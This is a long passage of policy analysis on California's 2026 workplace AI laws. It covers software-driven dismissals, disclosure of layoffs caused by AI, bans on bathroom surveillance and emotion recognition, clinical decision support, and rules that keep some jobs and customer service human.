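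In a later experiment, published in 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer of these errors if they expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. SB 947 puts some of this pressure on the employer through the notice and the burden of proof. But the contact person in the notice need not be the reviewer, so the person who approved Ana's dismissal may never have to explain it to her.

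A careful reviewer can also miss a mistake if he looks at the wrong evidence. The act lets him corroborate the decision with the same data the software used. He could recalculate Ana's rate from the scan records, get 82 again and approve the dismissal without learning that her scanner was broken. An independent investigation would have been harder to fake, so the late amendment that removed that requirement was probably the most damaging one for employees.

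The privacy agency's test for human involvement is stricter than SB 947's. A reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyze it together with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. SB 947 does not require the reviewer to have any special knowledge or consider other information, though it does bind the employer if the reviewer concludes that the output is wrong.

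The two sets of rules may work better together than the software companies feared. If a reviewer just signs whatever the system recommends, the decision counts as automated under the privacy agency's rules. A business subject to those rules must then give notice before using the system and let people opt out or appeal to a qualified reviewer. It could therefore have fewer duties if its reviewers actually evaluated the recommendations.

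Workload and rejection rates would help investigators tell whether reviewers are really checking the software's recommendations. A reviewer who handles 60 cases in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each, hardly enough to interview a witness. If reviewers approve all of 1,000 recommended dismissals, the software may be very accurate or the reviewers may not be checking, and an investigator would have to re-examine a sample to find out. SB 947 does not require employers to report these numbers, but the civil rights rules require them to keep ADS data and related employment records for four years, so the Labor Commissioner should have records to examine if she asks for them.

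## Layoffs caused by AI: what employers must disclose

SB 951, which Newsom also signed on 30 September, requires some employers to tell workers and the state when AI causes a mass layoff. It doesn't prevent job losses or extend the 60 days' notice that California already required. Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes wrote the bill. According to CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), the Assembly passed it 56 to 15 and the Senate gave its final approval 29 to 10, both above the two-thirds needed to override a veto. The text sets no start date, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, like most California laws signed in 2026.

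### The WARN notice before SB 951

A WARN notice takes its name from the federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act. It gives workers 60 days to look for another job or start training, and it warns local officials that many people may soon need help. California has its own version, Cal-WARN, which applies to smaller employers and to layoffs that affect a smaller share of the staff. The main rules, following the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951* (2026) and CalMatters, are:

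| | Federal WARN Act | Cal-WARN |
|---|---|---|
| Employers | 100 or more full-time employees | A facility with 75 or more full-time and part-time employees |
| Layoffs within 30 days | 500 or more people, or 50 to 499 if they make up at least 33% of full-time staff at the site | 50 or more people, whatever their share of the staff |
| Other events | A plant closing that affects 50 or more people | Any closure, a move of 100 miles or more, or moving a call center abroad |
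| Who receives the notice | The workers' union, or each worker if there is none; the state; the head of the local government | Each affected worker; the Employment Development Department; the local workforce board; the heads of the city and county governments |
| Cost of breaking the rule | Up to 60 days' back pay and benefits, plus a fine of up to $500 a day for not notifying the local government | The same back pay and benefits, plus a fine of up to $500 a day for not notifying state or local officials |

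Both laws cap back pay at half the days the person worked for the employer. An employer avoids the daily fine by paying workers what it owes them within three weeks. Workers, unions and local governments can sue under Cal-WARN, but workers cannot sue under the No Robo Bosses Act.

Neither law normally required an employer to explain why it was cutting jobs, so a layoff notice could usually omit that AI was taking over the work. Since January 2026, employers in California have had to state in these notices whether they will arrange help such as an orientation for job seekers, according to the Employment Development Department's *Amendments to the California Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act* (2026). They also have to describe the state's food assistance program.

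### What SB 951 adds

SB 951 keeps Cal-WARN's thresholds and 60-day notice period. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), an employer that already owes a notice must disclose more if AI or other automation caused the layoff. The notice must begin with the sentence "This notice is for a technology displacement" and give the number of layoffs substantially due to the technology, with the workers' occupations and locations. It must also identify the job functions that the technology will take over and the "specific category or type" of technology.

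These duties apply when technology causes a layoff "in whole or in substantial part" by replacing or automating jobs. The technology doesn't have to be AI, so a self-checkout machine could count. Suppose a company loses a major client in the month it installs a chatbot, and then lays off 60 people. The company probably has to disclose the chatbot's role if it accounts for 30 of the layoffs, but probably not if it accounts for five. The act does not define "substantial", so it is unclear where between those numbers the duty begins.

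This wording does not cover some layoffs connected to AI. According to the privacy committee's analysis, Oracle laid off 30,000 people in March to help pay for AI infrastructure. A company that cuts jobs to save money for data centers has not necessarily automated those jobs, so it could leave AI out of its notice.

The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the act does not explain how to categorize a tool. An employer could describe the same product by its brand name, as generative AI, or as productivity software. The Chamber warned that employers' answers would then be too inconsistent to be useful as data. The criticism is fair, but a standard form with a fixed list of categories would solve most of the problem.

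The Employment Development Department has to publish a summary of the AI notices and a statewide total every quarter. By 1 January 2028, it must also report to the legislature on how AI affects hiring. The act lists four possible subjects for the report:

- whether employers should have to give public notice when AI leads them to stop hiring for an occupation, and what the notice should contain
- hiring trends in occupations with different exposure to AI
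- how businesses use AI and how that affects their hiring
- existing research

The report has to include only "one or more" of these, so the department could apparently meet its duty by reviewing other people's studies, without saying whether the state should require a hiring notice.

### How the bill changed

The bill that Reyes introduced on 2 February was much stronger. Fisher Phillips told employers at the time that it would require 90 days' notice before AI displaced 25 workers or 25% of the workforce, whichever was less. It covered employers of any size, including governments, and counted independent contractors as workers. Companies with more than 100 workers would have had to give displaced staff the first chance to bid for other jobs, and could not have discharged them during the 90 days. *Labor unions urge Gov. Gavin Newsom, California lawmakers to rein in artificial intelligence*,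 the California Senate's article about the unions' February press conference, said that their bills included "restrictions on layoffs", a description that no longer fits SB 951.

By April, a coalition led by the Chamber was asking Reyes to bring the bill closer to Cal-WARN. It wanted 60 days' notice, a threshold of 75 employees, notice contents similar to Cal-WARN's, and no coverage of contractors. One reason it gave was that some layoffs could require notice under both Cal-WARN and the new law. The coalition eventually got all four changes for the layoff notice. The bill's 90-day notice period never looked very likely to survive, since Newsom had vetoed a 2023 bill that would have extended Cal-WARN notices from 60 days to 90.

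The Senate Appropriations Committee shortened the period to 60 days on 14 May. The May amendments also limited the bill to layoffs that AI caused "in whole". In June, Reyes raised the threshold from 25 workers to 50. The June version still added separate duties on top of Cal-WARN, according to a lawyer's analysis published by Thomson Reuters (2026).

The Assembly's privacy committee thought the overlap would confuse employers. Its analysis gave the example of a community college district that would have to send one kind of notice to its contractors and another to its employees. At the committee's request, Reyes agreed in July to move the layoff rules into Cal-WARN, so the layoff notice no longer covered contractors or public employers.

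The July rewrite also removed the right to bid for other jobs and the protection from discharge. Business groups and county governments had opposed the bidding right. The counties said it would conflict with civil service rules and with the seniority rights in union contracts. The new right could have put a displaced worker ahead of another union member who was waiting to be rehired.

One of the July changes helped the unions. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association that opposed the bill, argued that an employer could almost never show that AI alone had caused a layoff. The committee agreed and restored the February wording, which covered layoffs caused by AI "in whole or in substantial part". Without this change, hardly any employer would have had to disclose anything.

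The last big cut to the bill, an amendment on 21 August, removed a requirement that employers notify the state when AI led them to permanently stop hiring for an occupation. The amendment replaced it with the 2028 report. The Senate's final analysis, included on the CalMatters page, records the change but doesn't identify who asked for it or give a reason.

Cost may have been one reason. The Labor Commissioner's office expected to spend about $1.5 million in the first year and $1.4 million a year after that, mostly on enforcing the hiring notice. It thought it would need outside AI experts to find out whether a company had quietly stopped hiring. The Chamber also argued that the state's new unemployment dashboard already collected the main data. This argument is weak against a hiring notice because the dashboard misses many people looking for a first job.

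The final text also drops a requirement, still in the bill in mid-August, that employers name the company that made or sold the AI system. Employers had warned that naming it could reveal trade secrets and business relationships. Even after these cuts, the California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* called the bill's requirements "burdensome". That seems exaggerated for the final version, since an employer that already has to send a notice only needs to add a heading and a few facts about the layoff.

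### A chatbot replaces 60 support workers

Suppose a company has 400 full-time employees at one site in California, including 90 in customer support. It installs a chatbot and plans to lay off 60 of the 90 on 1 June 2027. All 60 have worked there for more than a year, and the chatbot is the main reason for the layoff.

The company owes no notice under the federal law, because 60 people are only 15% of its staff. (If it closed the whole support department, the federal rule on closings could apply.) The state rules would differ as follows:

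| | Cal-WARN before SB 951 | February version of SB 951 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice required | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Last day to give it | 2 April | 3 March | 2 April |
| What it must say about the chatbot | Nothing | What it is, who made or sold it, why the company uses it and what work it will do | What type of system it is and what work it will do |
| First chance at other jobs in the company | No | Yes | No |
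| Protection from discharge during the notice period | No | Yes | No |

Under the final law, the 60 workers lose their jobs on the same day as under the old one, but they learn why. A support worker who knows that a chatbot can now answer billing questions might train for different work instead of applying for the same job at a company that may soon buy the same software. Knowing the reason is useful to her, but much less useful than another month's pay or a job elsewhere in the company.

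If the company sends no notice, it could owe each worker up to 60 days' pay. At $1,200 a week, that is about $10,300 each, or roughly $617,000 for all 60 workers, before benefits. The daily fines would add at most $30,000 over the same period, so back pay is the stronger deterrent.

The consequences are less clear if the company sends the notice on time but doesn't mention the chatbot. The legislature's analysts expected Cal-WARN's existing penalties to apply, but the $500 fine is for failing to give notice under one part of the statute, and another part requires the AI details. The company could argue that it gave the notice and only left out some of the contents. The Labor Commissioner can examine the company's records and issue a citation, but a court may have to decide whether the omission also entitles the workers to back pay.

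The company could avoid these requirements by making smaller cuts. If it laid off 40 people, it would owe no notice under the final law, although the February version would have required it. It could also lay off 30 people in June and another 30 in August. Cal-WARN counts layoffs within 30 days, so neither group would reach the threshold of 50. The February version counted job losses over 12 months and would have covered both groups.

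Suppose instead that the company lays nobody off but stops hiring support staff. If 30 leave each year, the department shrinks from 90 people to 30 in two years. The same 60 jobs disappear, but the company doesn't have to notify anyone because nobody has been laid off. The February version of the bill would have required it to report the unfilled jobs to the state and local officials. SB 951 defines this situation as a "technological cessation in hiring", but only for the 2028 report.

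This is a serious gap, since there is stronger evidence that AI is reducing the hiring of young people than that it is causing mass layoffs. A hiring notice would have given the state a record of where entry-level jobs were disappearing, though it would not have reached the people who missed out on them, because nobody knows who they are.

### New York's automation question

New York added a question about automation to its WARN form in 2025, which provides an early test of whether employers will disclose that AI caused a layoff. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group told the California legislature that employers had since filed more than 160 notices and attributed none of the layoffs solely to AI.

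No employer is known to have blamed a layoff solely on AI, according to a letter from an opponent of SB 951 that the privacy committee quoted on 1 July. That may have changed since. The letter does not show how many employers, if any, named automation as one reason among several.

Employers across the country blamed AI for roughly 5% of the job cuts they announced in 2025. At the same rate, about eight of New York's 160 notices would have mentioned AI, but none did. AI may have caused very few layoffs in New York, but the difference suggests that employers give different reasons to different audiences. The comparison is crude, since announcements and notices are not the same thing.

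Employers have good reasons to emphasize AI when explaining layoffs to stakeholders but not when reporting them to the state. In a Resume.org survey of 1,000 US hiring managers, which the privacy committee cites, 59% said they emphasized AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders". Telling the state has few such benefits, and it can bring bad publicity, give a union something to use in contract talks, and show competitors what the company has automated. An employer can also honestly answer no if AI was only a minor reason for the layoff.

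California's law improves on New York's question by covering layoffs that AI caused in substantial part, even if it wasn't the only cause. But the law may work less well in another respect, because it doesn't require every employer to answer yes or no. An employer that thinks AI played only a small part sends an ordinary notice, and the state can't tell whether that employer considered the question carefully, ignored it or hid the answer.

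Public statements may be the best way to catch employers who hide AI's role in layoffs. In February 2026, Jack Dorsey, head of the payments company Block, publicly linked a 40% cut in its staff to AI. If an executive said this in 2027 and the company then sent an ordinary notice, workers could use the statement in court. The February version of SB 951 would have let anyone report an employer to the Labor Commissioner with evidence such as public statements, securities filings and shareholder reports. The final law has no such procedure, so unless unions and workers' lawyers compare the notices with what companies tell investors, the state's quarterly totals will probably be too low. Low totals in 2027 would then be poor evidence that AI is causing few layoffs.

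## Surveillance and emotion recognition at work

On 30 September, Newsom also signed two bills about workplace monitoring. AB 1331 bans surveillance of employees in workplace bathrooms. AB 1883 bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer employees' emotions or collect data from their nervous systems. Unlike the layoff law, both affect workers whose jobs are secure. The legislature narrowed both bills heavily before passing them.

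### How AB 1331 shrank to bathrooms

Assemblymember Sade Elhawary introduced AB 1331 in February 2025. The successive drafts in CalMatters' *AB 1331* (2026) show how much of it disappeared:

| | February 2025 | July 2025 | As signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected places | Bathrooms, changing areas, breakrooms, cafeterias and similar areas; homes and personal vehicles unless monitoring was "strictly necessary" | Employee-only bathrooms, locker rooms, changing areas, breakrooms, lactation spaces and cafeterias | Workplace bathrooms |
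| Off-duty hours | Employer must disable monitoring tools | Worker may leave them behind | No rule |
| Implanted tracking devices | Employer may not require them | Employer may not require them | No rule |
| Independent contractors | Protected | Protected | Not protected |
| Ban on retaliation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worker's right to sue | Yes | No | No |

Cutting the implant rule probably matters little, because a 2007 state law already bans forcing anyone to have an identification device implanted, but the other cuts were more serious.

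Dozens of chambers of commerce opposed the bill, as did the League of California Cities, the California Hospital Association and several associations of police officers and sheriff's deputies. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that the bill defined surveillance tools so broadly that they could include keycards or an email storage system. The law firm Fisher Phillips warned employers that managers often have no fixed breaks, so nobody would know when they were off duty. It also said the bill could weaken efforts to prevent harassment in breakrooms. But the July draft already let employers film breakrooms without sound for safety, and review the footage if a worker, the police or a court asked for it.

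The Assembly passed the bill 55 to 15 in June 2025, but it stalled in the Senate that September. CBS News' *Your boss could be watching* reported that too few senators supported it, and SHRM credited its own lobbying. In August 2026 the legislature revived the bill and limited it to bathrooms. It then passed the Senate 28 to 5 and the Assembly 61 to 7.

Another section of the Labor Code already banned employers from making audio or video recordings in bathrooms, locker rooms and changing rooms. AB 1331 extends the protection in bathrooms to other tools, such as location trackers and software that counts minutes. The Federation describes it as a ban on AI surveillance, but it applies whether or not a tool uses AI.

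Employees may leave monitoring devices outside the bathroom, unless the law requires them to stay available during breaks. An employer can still require them to carry a badge or personal alarm for identification, safety or unlocking the door, but that device must not detect or record audio or video, or have AI built in.

The act also lets employers check their tools for "one-time entry and exit". The July 2025 draft allowed this only for health and safety, and barred employers from using it to track how often a worker went. The final act has neither condition, so employers can probably still learn how long someone was away, which worries many workers. According to a worker's account in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1883* (2026), Amazon could issue a written warning for 30 minutes of "time off task" in a day, including trips to the bathroom. A warehouse worker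 who leaves her scanner at the door has privacy inside, but the idle scanner still shows how long she was gone. A 2021 California law gives her some protection by barring warehouse quotas that prevent workers from using the bathroom.

### What AB 1883 bans

Assemblymember Isaac Bryan wrote AB 1883. The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) bars employers from using an AI surveillance tool on employees for "recognizing, or making inferences or predictions about, an individual's emotional state" or for collecting neural data.

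The act defines neural data as information generated by measuring activity in an employee's brain, spinal cord or other nerves, such as brainwaves recorded by a headband. The definition excludes information inferred from other sources, such as a camera system's estimate that a driver is tired based on drooping eyelids. The act does not define "emotional state".

It covers private and public employers, including the University of California. Like the No Robo Bosses Act, it exempts monitoring that federal aviation, space or defense rules and contracts make reasonably necessary.

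A second exception is much less clear. The act says it does not prohibit using a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. The April draft allowed safety tools only if they did not infer emotions or collect neural data. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2026) reads the final wording the same way. But that reading would make the exception pointless, since it would permit only what the act never banned, and courts usually try to avoid such interpretations.

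The safety clause matters for products such as SmartCap, a headband sold to mining companies that measures brainwaves to detect fatigue. A mine can use the headband to keep an exhausted driver from crashing if the clause is a real exception, but probably has to stop using it otherwise.

On 21 August, the Senate narrowed the bill's ban on emotion recognition tools, which helped employers considerably. The 13 August version banned AI tools "capable of" inferring emotions. Many general AI systems can comment on someone's tone if asked, so an employer could have broken that rule by owning ordinary software. The new wording covers tools that an employer uses "for" this purpose, so the state may now have to show what the employer was doing with the software.

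The Senate also removed rules on identifying people by their walk, on using facial recognition in disciplinary decisions, and on inferring whether workers were exercising their legal rights. The No Robo Bosses Act seems not to cover software that estimates which employees are likely to unionize, but the rule on inferring the exercise of legal rights would have.

### Enforcement and dates

Like the layoff law, neither act sets a start date, so both should take effect on 1 January 2027.

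The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce both acts in much the same way as the No Robo Bosses Act, with penalties of up to $500 per violation.

Barnes & Thornburg points out that the total penalty depends on what counts as one violation. If 50 call center employees each take 40 calls a day with banned software running, the maximum is $25,000 if each employee counts once, or $1 million for a single day if each call counts. The act does not specify which count applies.

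Employees generally cannot sue under AB 1883. Amendments in the Senate Appropriations Committee removed that right, according to the California Hospital Association. One sentence in the final text still lists "an employee" among those who may recover a penalty, probably by mistake. A worker's lawyer might try to rely on it, but the legislature wrote in its own analysis that it had deleted the right to sue.

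### How software assigns an emotion to a voice

Emotion recognition software for calls separates the worker's voice from the caller's and cuts it into short clips. It then measures features of each clip, such as pitch, loudness, pace and the length of pauses. Many newer systems use a neural network that learns patterns directly from the sound.

A model trained on clips that people have labeled "angry", "happy" or "neutral" then estimates how well each label fits. For a representative who speaks quickly at an even pitch, it might give 60% neutral, 25% angry and 15% happy. Another rule turns these scores into an instruction, and the vendor might set it to show a prompt whenever the "happy" score stays below 20% for half a minute.

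In 2019, Kevin Roose reported in The New York Times that MetLife's call center software, made by Cogito, showed a representative a speedometer when he spoke too fast, a coffee cup when he sounded tired, and a heart when he didn't sound empathetic enough.

The software measures only sound. It links sound to feelings through the labels on its training clips, and these labels are often unreliable. Some of the clips come from actors. For *CREMA-D* (2014), Houwei Cao and colleagues recorded 91 actors speaking 12 sentences in six emotional styles. People who heard only the audio picked the intended emotion 40.9% of the time, compared with about 17% for random guessing. The actors were trying to convey one emotion at a time, while a receptionist on a real call isn't performing and may be tired, worried and patient at once.

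Developers can use recordings of natural speech instead, but the people who label them often disagree. If three out of five listeners call a clip neutral and two call it sad, a developer may label it neutral and train the model as if all five had agreed.

*Developing a Top-tier Framework in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge for Categorized Emotion Prediction*, by Tiantian Feng and colleagues, describes their entry in a 2025 competition to identify eight emotions in natural speech from podcasts. Their team finished in the top three. One of their models beat more than 95% of submissions with a score just above 0.4, averaged across the eight emotions, where 1 is perfect. A model would score 0.4 for anger if 100 clips were angry and it labeled 100 clips as angry, but got 40 of those labels right.

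That is far better than chance, and newer models may do better. Companies that sell call center software have many more real calls to learn from than academics do, but having more calls doesn't solve the problem of deciding what each worker felt.

Some workers are likely to get worse scores because of how they speak. Languages use pitch and rhythm differently, so a model trained mostly on native English speakers could misclassify an accent as coldness. Parkinson's disease often makes speech quieter and flatter, and some autistic people speak with an unusual rhythm. The software could prompt any of these workers to show more empathy even when they are listening carefully.

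In *Gender De-Biasing in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2019), Cristina Gorrostieta and colleagues at Cogito reported that models were consistently less accurate for women than for men when judging how energized a speaker sounded. Changing how the models were trained reduced the difference. Vendors can therefore test for bias and reduce it, but customers and workers need to see the results to know whether they have.

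Even an accurate tool can produce mostly false warnings if real problems are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 calls are truly cold. A tool that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest will issue 40 correct warnings and 95 false ones, so about 70% of its warnings will be wrong. A worker who is usually polite would see mostly false warnings, which could explain why someone would find the prompts maddening even if the vendor's accuracy figures are good.

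### Would the law stop the hospital's software?

Nicolle Pillion, who spoke in San Francisco, said her hospital's call software gave her instructions on how to change how she sounds. Most parts of AB 1883 are easy to apply to her case. The hospital is an employer, and she appears to be its employee. The software is a surveillance tool because it collects her communications by means other than a person listening. The act's definition of AI includes any system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, which almost certainly covers a trained voice model.

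The difficult question is whether the software infers an emotional state. A vendor could say it judges only how a worker sounds. The act probably allows a prompt to slow down, because the prompt is based on words per minute and involves no claim about the worker's feelings. The vendor might make the same argument about empathy, which can mean a professional skill that a calm or bored employee can display.

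I don't think this argument works for the software as Pillion described it. According to CBS News, the software repeatedly told her that she lacked "emotional empathy". To conclude that from pitch and pace, it would have to infer her emotional response to the patient. The legislature's analysis also lists Cogito's call center product as an example of what the bill would regulate, and describes the product's purpose as ensuring a "happy and receptive tone". Courts often consult such analyses when a law is unclear.

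The vendor could also redesign the software to detect the patient's distress and suggest a response, then argue that the act allows this. The act bans inferring "an individual's" emotional state, which could include a patient's, but it applies to tools used "on employees", so a court could read it either way.

The hospital could also cite safety, since a patient who feels dismissed may leave out a symptom. This argument seems weak, because the same reasoning could make almost any customer service rule a safety rule. Pillion worried that the prompts distract staff from listening for emergencies.

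The simplest way around the act is to change the prompts. The hospital could probably keep the software if it only prompted her to speak more slowly and pause more often, without scoring empathy. It would no longer assess her feelings, but she would still get the pop-ups.

AB 1883 does even less for the San Jose security guard who complained about listening devices in company cars. The act doesn't stop employers from recording or analyzing conversations unless they use AI to infer emotions, though other state laws restrict secret recording.

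### The European Union's ban

The European Union has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools since 2 February 2025 under its AI Act, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The two laws differ in several ways:

| | AB 1883 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Employers | Employers, schools and companies that sell the systems |
| Job applicants | Not protected | Protected, according to the European Commission |
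| Evidence the software uses | Any kind | Biometric data, such as a voice or face |
| Brainwaves and other neural data | Collection with AI tools banned | Inferring emotions from them banned |
| Maximum penalty | $500 per violation, plus possible punitive damages | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

The EU law is clearer about what an emotion is. Its preamble lists examples such as happiness, anger and satisfaction, and excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, so a system that warns tired truck drivers falls outside the ban. Under the preamble, detecting a smile, a raised voice or a whisper is not emotion recognition either, unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. A European vendor could still make much the same argument as one in California.

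The European Commission published non-binding guidelines on the ban in February 2025. They bar call centers from tracking employees' emotions through their voices, but allow them to track customers' emotions. They also allow companies to use emotion recognition for an employee's own training if the results don't reach human resources staff and can't affect the employee's assessment or promotion.

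Under the guidelines' narrow reading, the safety exception covers protecting life and health, but not preventing theft or fraud, or general monitoring of stress. Pillion's hospital would probably have to stop scoring her empathy under these rules, unless it could show that only she saw the results.

California's law is broader in one respect. The Commission does not treat software that infers emotions from written text as emotion recognition, because text is not biometric data. AB 1883 has no such limit, so it could cover software that reads employees' chat messages and rates their mood.

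### Employers' reasons for monitoring

A business coalition told the Assembly's privacy committee that AB 1883 could block tools that detect shouting or calls for help, spot unsafe driving, or flag inappropriate behavior toward customers. Fresno County worried about its ability to respond to threats of violence at work. These are good reasons to monitor some workplaces, but few of them require software that infers emotions. A microphone can detect a loud noise without any software inferring anger, and a camera can detect a phone in a driver's hand. The privacy group Oakland Privacy argued that other methods could do all of these jobs just as well. That is probably true for shouting and phone use but less clear for fatigue, which a brainwave sensor might detect before a camera picks up the driver's eyes closing.

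Employers such as Amazon often say that surveillance makes workers safer, but the committee cited an Oxfam report in which worker groups described high injury rates at Amazon warehouses despite extensive monitoring. This does not show that monitoring caused the injuries, though monitoring that pushes people to work faster plausibly could.

Employers also want better service. MetLife, which used Cogito's software with 1,500 call center employees, told Roose that customer satisfaction had risen 13% with it. That would be a substantial benefit if the software caused it, but the figure is MetLife's own, and some of the improvement may have come from prompts about pace, which AB 1883 seems to allow. A hospital can also measure quality by asking patients whether they got the right appointment, or by having a supervisor listen to a sample of calls.

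Training is the best case for an exception. A new employee might want private feedback on how she comes across, much as a public speaker practices in front of a camera. AB 1883 has no exception for consent, so her employer apparently can't offer this even if she asks. The EU's approach seems better to me here, though it relies on the employer keeping the scores away from her managers, and she would have trouble finding out if they saw them.

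## Hospitals, schools and call centers, and the final count of bills

In September 2026 Newsom also signed four laws that keep a person in a particular job or task. Two protect jobs directly. SB 928 reserves teaching posts at California State University for people, and AB 2148 does the same for staff jobs in public schools. AB 1979 mainly protects patients in health care, and AB 1609 gives customers a way to reach a human agent. Those two laws benefit health workers and call center staff less directly.

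### Clinical decisions

AB 1979, by Assemblymember Mia Bonta, applies to health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use clinical decision support systems. These programs analyze a patient's data and suggest, for example, a diagnosis or level of risk. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* requires these employers to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" when software informs a patient's care.

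A second rule probably does more to protect jobs. According to the bill digest on CalMatters, employers may not use AI to independently perform any clinical function that legally requires a professional license, so a hospital can't give a registered nurse's licensed duties to a voice bot. But the rule probably wouldn't protect Nicolle Pillion, who schedules appointments by phone, because that work doesn't normally require a license.

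The California Nurses Association sponsored the bill, which was stricter in its early version. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) describes the April draft, which required employers to ensure that no clinical decision was based solely on the software's output. The draft also required a professional to exercise independent judgment when approving a decision based on that output.

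Suppose a program rates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as low, and a busy nurse accepts the rating without examining the patient. The hospital would have broken the law under the April draft, because nobody exercised judgment. It may have complied with the final law if the nurse was free to disagree and had time to do so.

The change seems to have satisfied the hospitals. In May, Farouk (2026) wrote on behalf of the California Hospital Association to ask the Assembly to vote no. In *AB 1979 (Bonta)*, Farouk argued that AI saves lives and reduces burnout, and that clinicians already use it only as a tool. The association's *AB 1979 (Bonta, D-Alameda)* lists its final position as neutral. The neutral position is decent evidence that hospitals don't expect the law to burden them much.

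AB 1979 also extends medical confidentiality rules to health chatbots, according to Maxwell (2026) in *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*. This provision does not concern jobs.

### University and school staff

SB 928 covers the 22 campuses of California State University. Senator Sabrina Cervantes wrote it, and the California Faculty Association and the Federation sponsored it, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 928* (2026). The bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 928* requires every faculty employee, including part-time and temporary staff, to be a person. The instructor of record, who is officially responsible for a course, must also be a person qualified to teach it. Staff may still use AI tools in their work.

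The law is mostly preventive. Piedmont Exedra's *Cal State faculty push to prevent AI tools from replacing them* found few examples of the university trying to replace faculty with AI, and no lawmaker had opposed the bill. But the union had some reason to worry. The university signed a $17 million contract with OpenAI in 2025 and later renewed it, according to KALW's *New bill would halt AI from replacing Cal State professors* (2026). Cervantes complained that colleges were often adding AI to their courses "without any boundaries or guardrails".

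Cervantes had already carried a similar bill for community colleges, which passed the State Senate 37 to 0 in 2024, according to her office's *Cervantes Bill to Protect Community College Faculty from Encroachment by Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Few politicians seem to want to defend replacing professors with AI, at least while no college is openly proposing it.

SB 928 does more to ensure that a course has a human instructor than to protect the number of instructors. Suppose a university merges ten writing classes of 30 students, each taught by a different lecturer, into one course of 300. It keeps one lecturer as the instructor of record and uses AI to comment on drafts and answer questions. The other nine lecturers lose their classes, but the university has probably obeyed the law. Limits on class size or workload in a union contract would do more to prevent this.

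AB 2148, by Assemblymember Al Muratsuchi, requires public school employees and contractors to be people, not AI, according to the California Federation of Labor Unions. The teachers' union CFT sponsored it. If the bill didn't cover contractors, a district could keep its own staff human while paying a company for an AI tutor. But schools also buy educational software, and it may be hard to say when a program is doing a contractor's job rather than serving as a tool.

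### A person within 15 minutes

AB 1609, by Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, requires businesses to provide a human customer service representative within 15 minutes of a request. The Communications Workers of America (CWA), which represents many call center workers, sponsored it.

The number of jobs this protects depends on how often customers ask for a person. Suppose 120 customers an hour ask a company for a human agent, and each conversation takes ten minutes. That is 1,200 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep 20 agents constantly busy, and the company needs a few more to meet the time limit during busy periods. If a better chatbot cuts the requests to 30 an hour, the company needs only five agents and a small reserve, so it could cut most of the jobs and still answer everyone on time.

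The law therefore protects call center workers from companies that make it impossible for customers to reach them, but not from software that customers prefer. That seems a reasonable limit for a consumer law, though a union mainly concerned with jobs would probably want more protection.

AB 1609 requires a human representative, according to the Federation's short description, which doesn't mention where that person must work. If the law has no rule on location, a company could comply by using agents overseas. The law would then do little for workers in disputes like the one at SoCalGas, where the union objected to sending call center jobs abroad.

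### Which nine bills?

CBS News did not name the nine bills that union leaders asked Newsom to sign on 4 September. Eight of them can be inferred from later reports with some confidence.

The four bills on dismissal, layoffs and surveillance belong on the list because the Federation sponsored them. Johnson names the California Nurses Association and the CWA among the unions behind the nine, which suggests that AB 1979 and AB 1609 are included. The first version of Johnson's article, on Lost Coast Outpost, describes two health care bills, SB 903 and AB 2575, that were still undecided that afternoon.

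The ninth bill is less certain. SB 928 would fit, since the Federation co-sponsored it and says Newsom signed it in September. AB 2148 is less likely, because Johnson does not name its sponsor, the CFT, among the unions behind the nine bills.

But Johnson added the actors' union SAG-AFTRA to the list of sponsors in the updated article. None of the other eight bills is known to have come from the union, so the ninth probably did. The best candidate is a bill requiring companies to label AI-generated performers, which Merchant reports Newsom signed in September. Another is a bill on people's rights to their own likeness, which Newsom signed on 30 September.

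| Bill | Subject | Union sponsor | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 947 | Firing and discipline by software | The Federation and the Teamsters | Signed 30 September |
| SB 951 | Disclosure of layoffs caused by AI | The Federation | Signed 30 September |
| AB 1331 | Surveillance in workplace bathrooms | The Federation and the Teamsters | Signed 30 September |
| AB 1883 | Emotion recognition and neural data | The Federation and the Teamsters | Signed 30 September |
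| AB 1979 | Clinicians' professional judgment | California Nurses Association | Signed 30 September |
| AB 1609 | Access to human customer service | CWA | Signed earlier in September |
| Number uncertain | Probably labels for AI-generated performers | Probably SAG-AFTRA | Signed in September |
| AB 2575 | Health workers who override AI | Probably California Nurses Association | Vetoed 30 September |
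| SB 903 | Replacing mental health workers with AI | Unclear | Vetoed 30 September |

So Newsom did not sign all seven on the last day. The total also depends on which bills one counts. Merchant reports that Newsom also vetoed a bill that would have required public employers to give unions 45 days' notice before buying or introducing AI that affects their workers. Adding that bill, along with SB 928 and AB 2148, would change the total from seven out of nine to nine out of 12, almost the same share.

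### The two vetoes

Assemblymember Liz Ortega's AB 2575 would have backed up AB 1979 with rights for individual workers. The amended text in LegiScan's *Bill Text* would have required employers to tell clinicians in writing that they may override the software when good care or the law requires it. It would also have banned retaliation and let workers complain to the Labor Commissioner.

If the nurse overrides the patient's low sepsis score and orders more checks, her manager might later discipline her for ignoring the system too often. AB 2575 would have let her file a complaint about retaliation. Under AB 1979, she could argue that a hospital that punishes people for using their judgment has not taken reasonable steps to preserve it. This is a decent argument, but her remedy is less certain.

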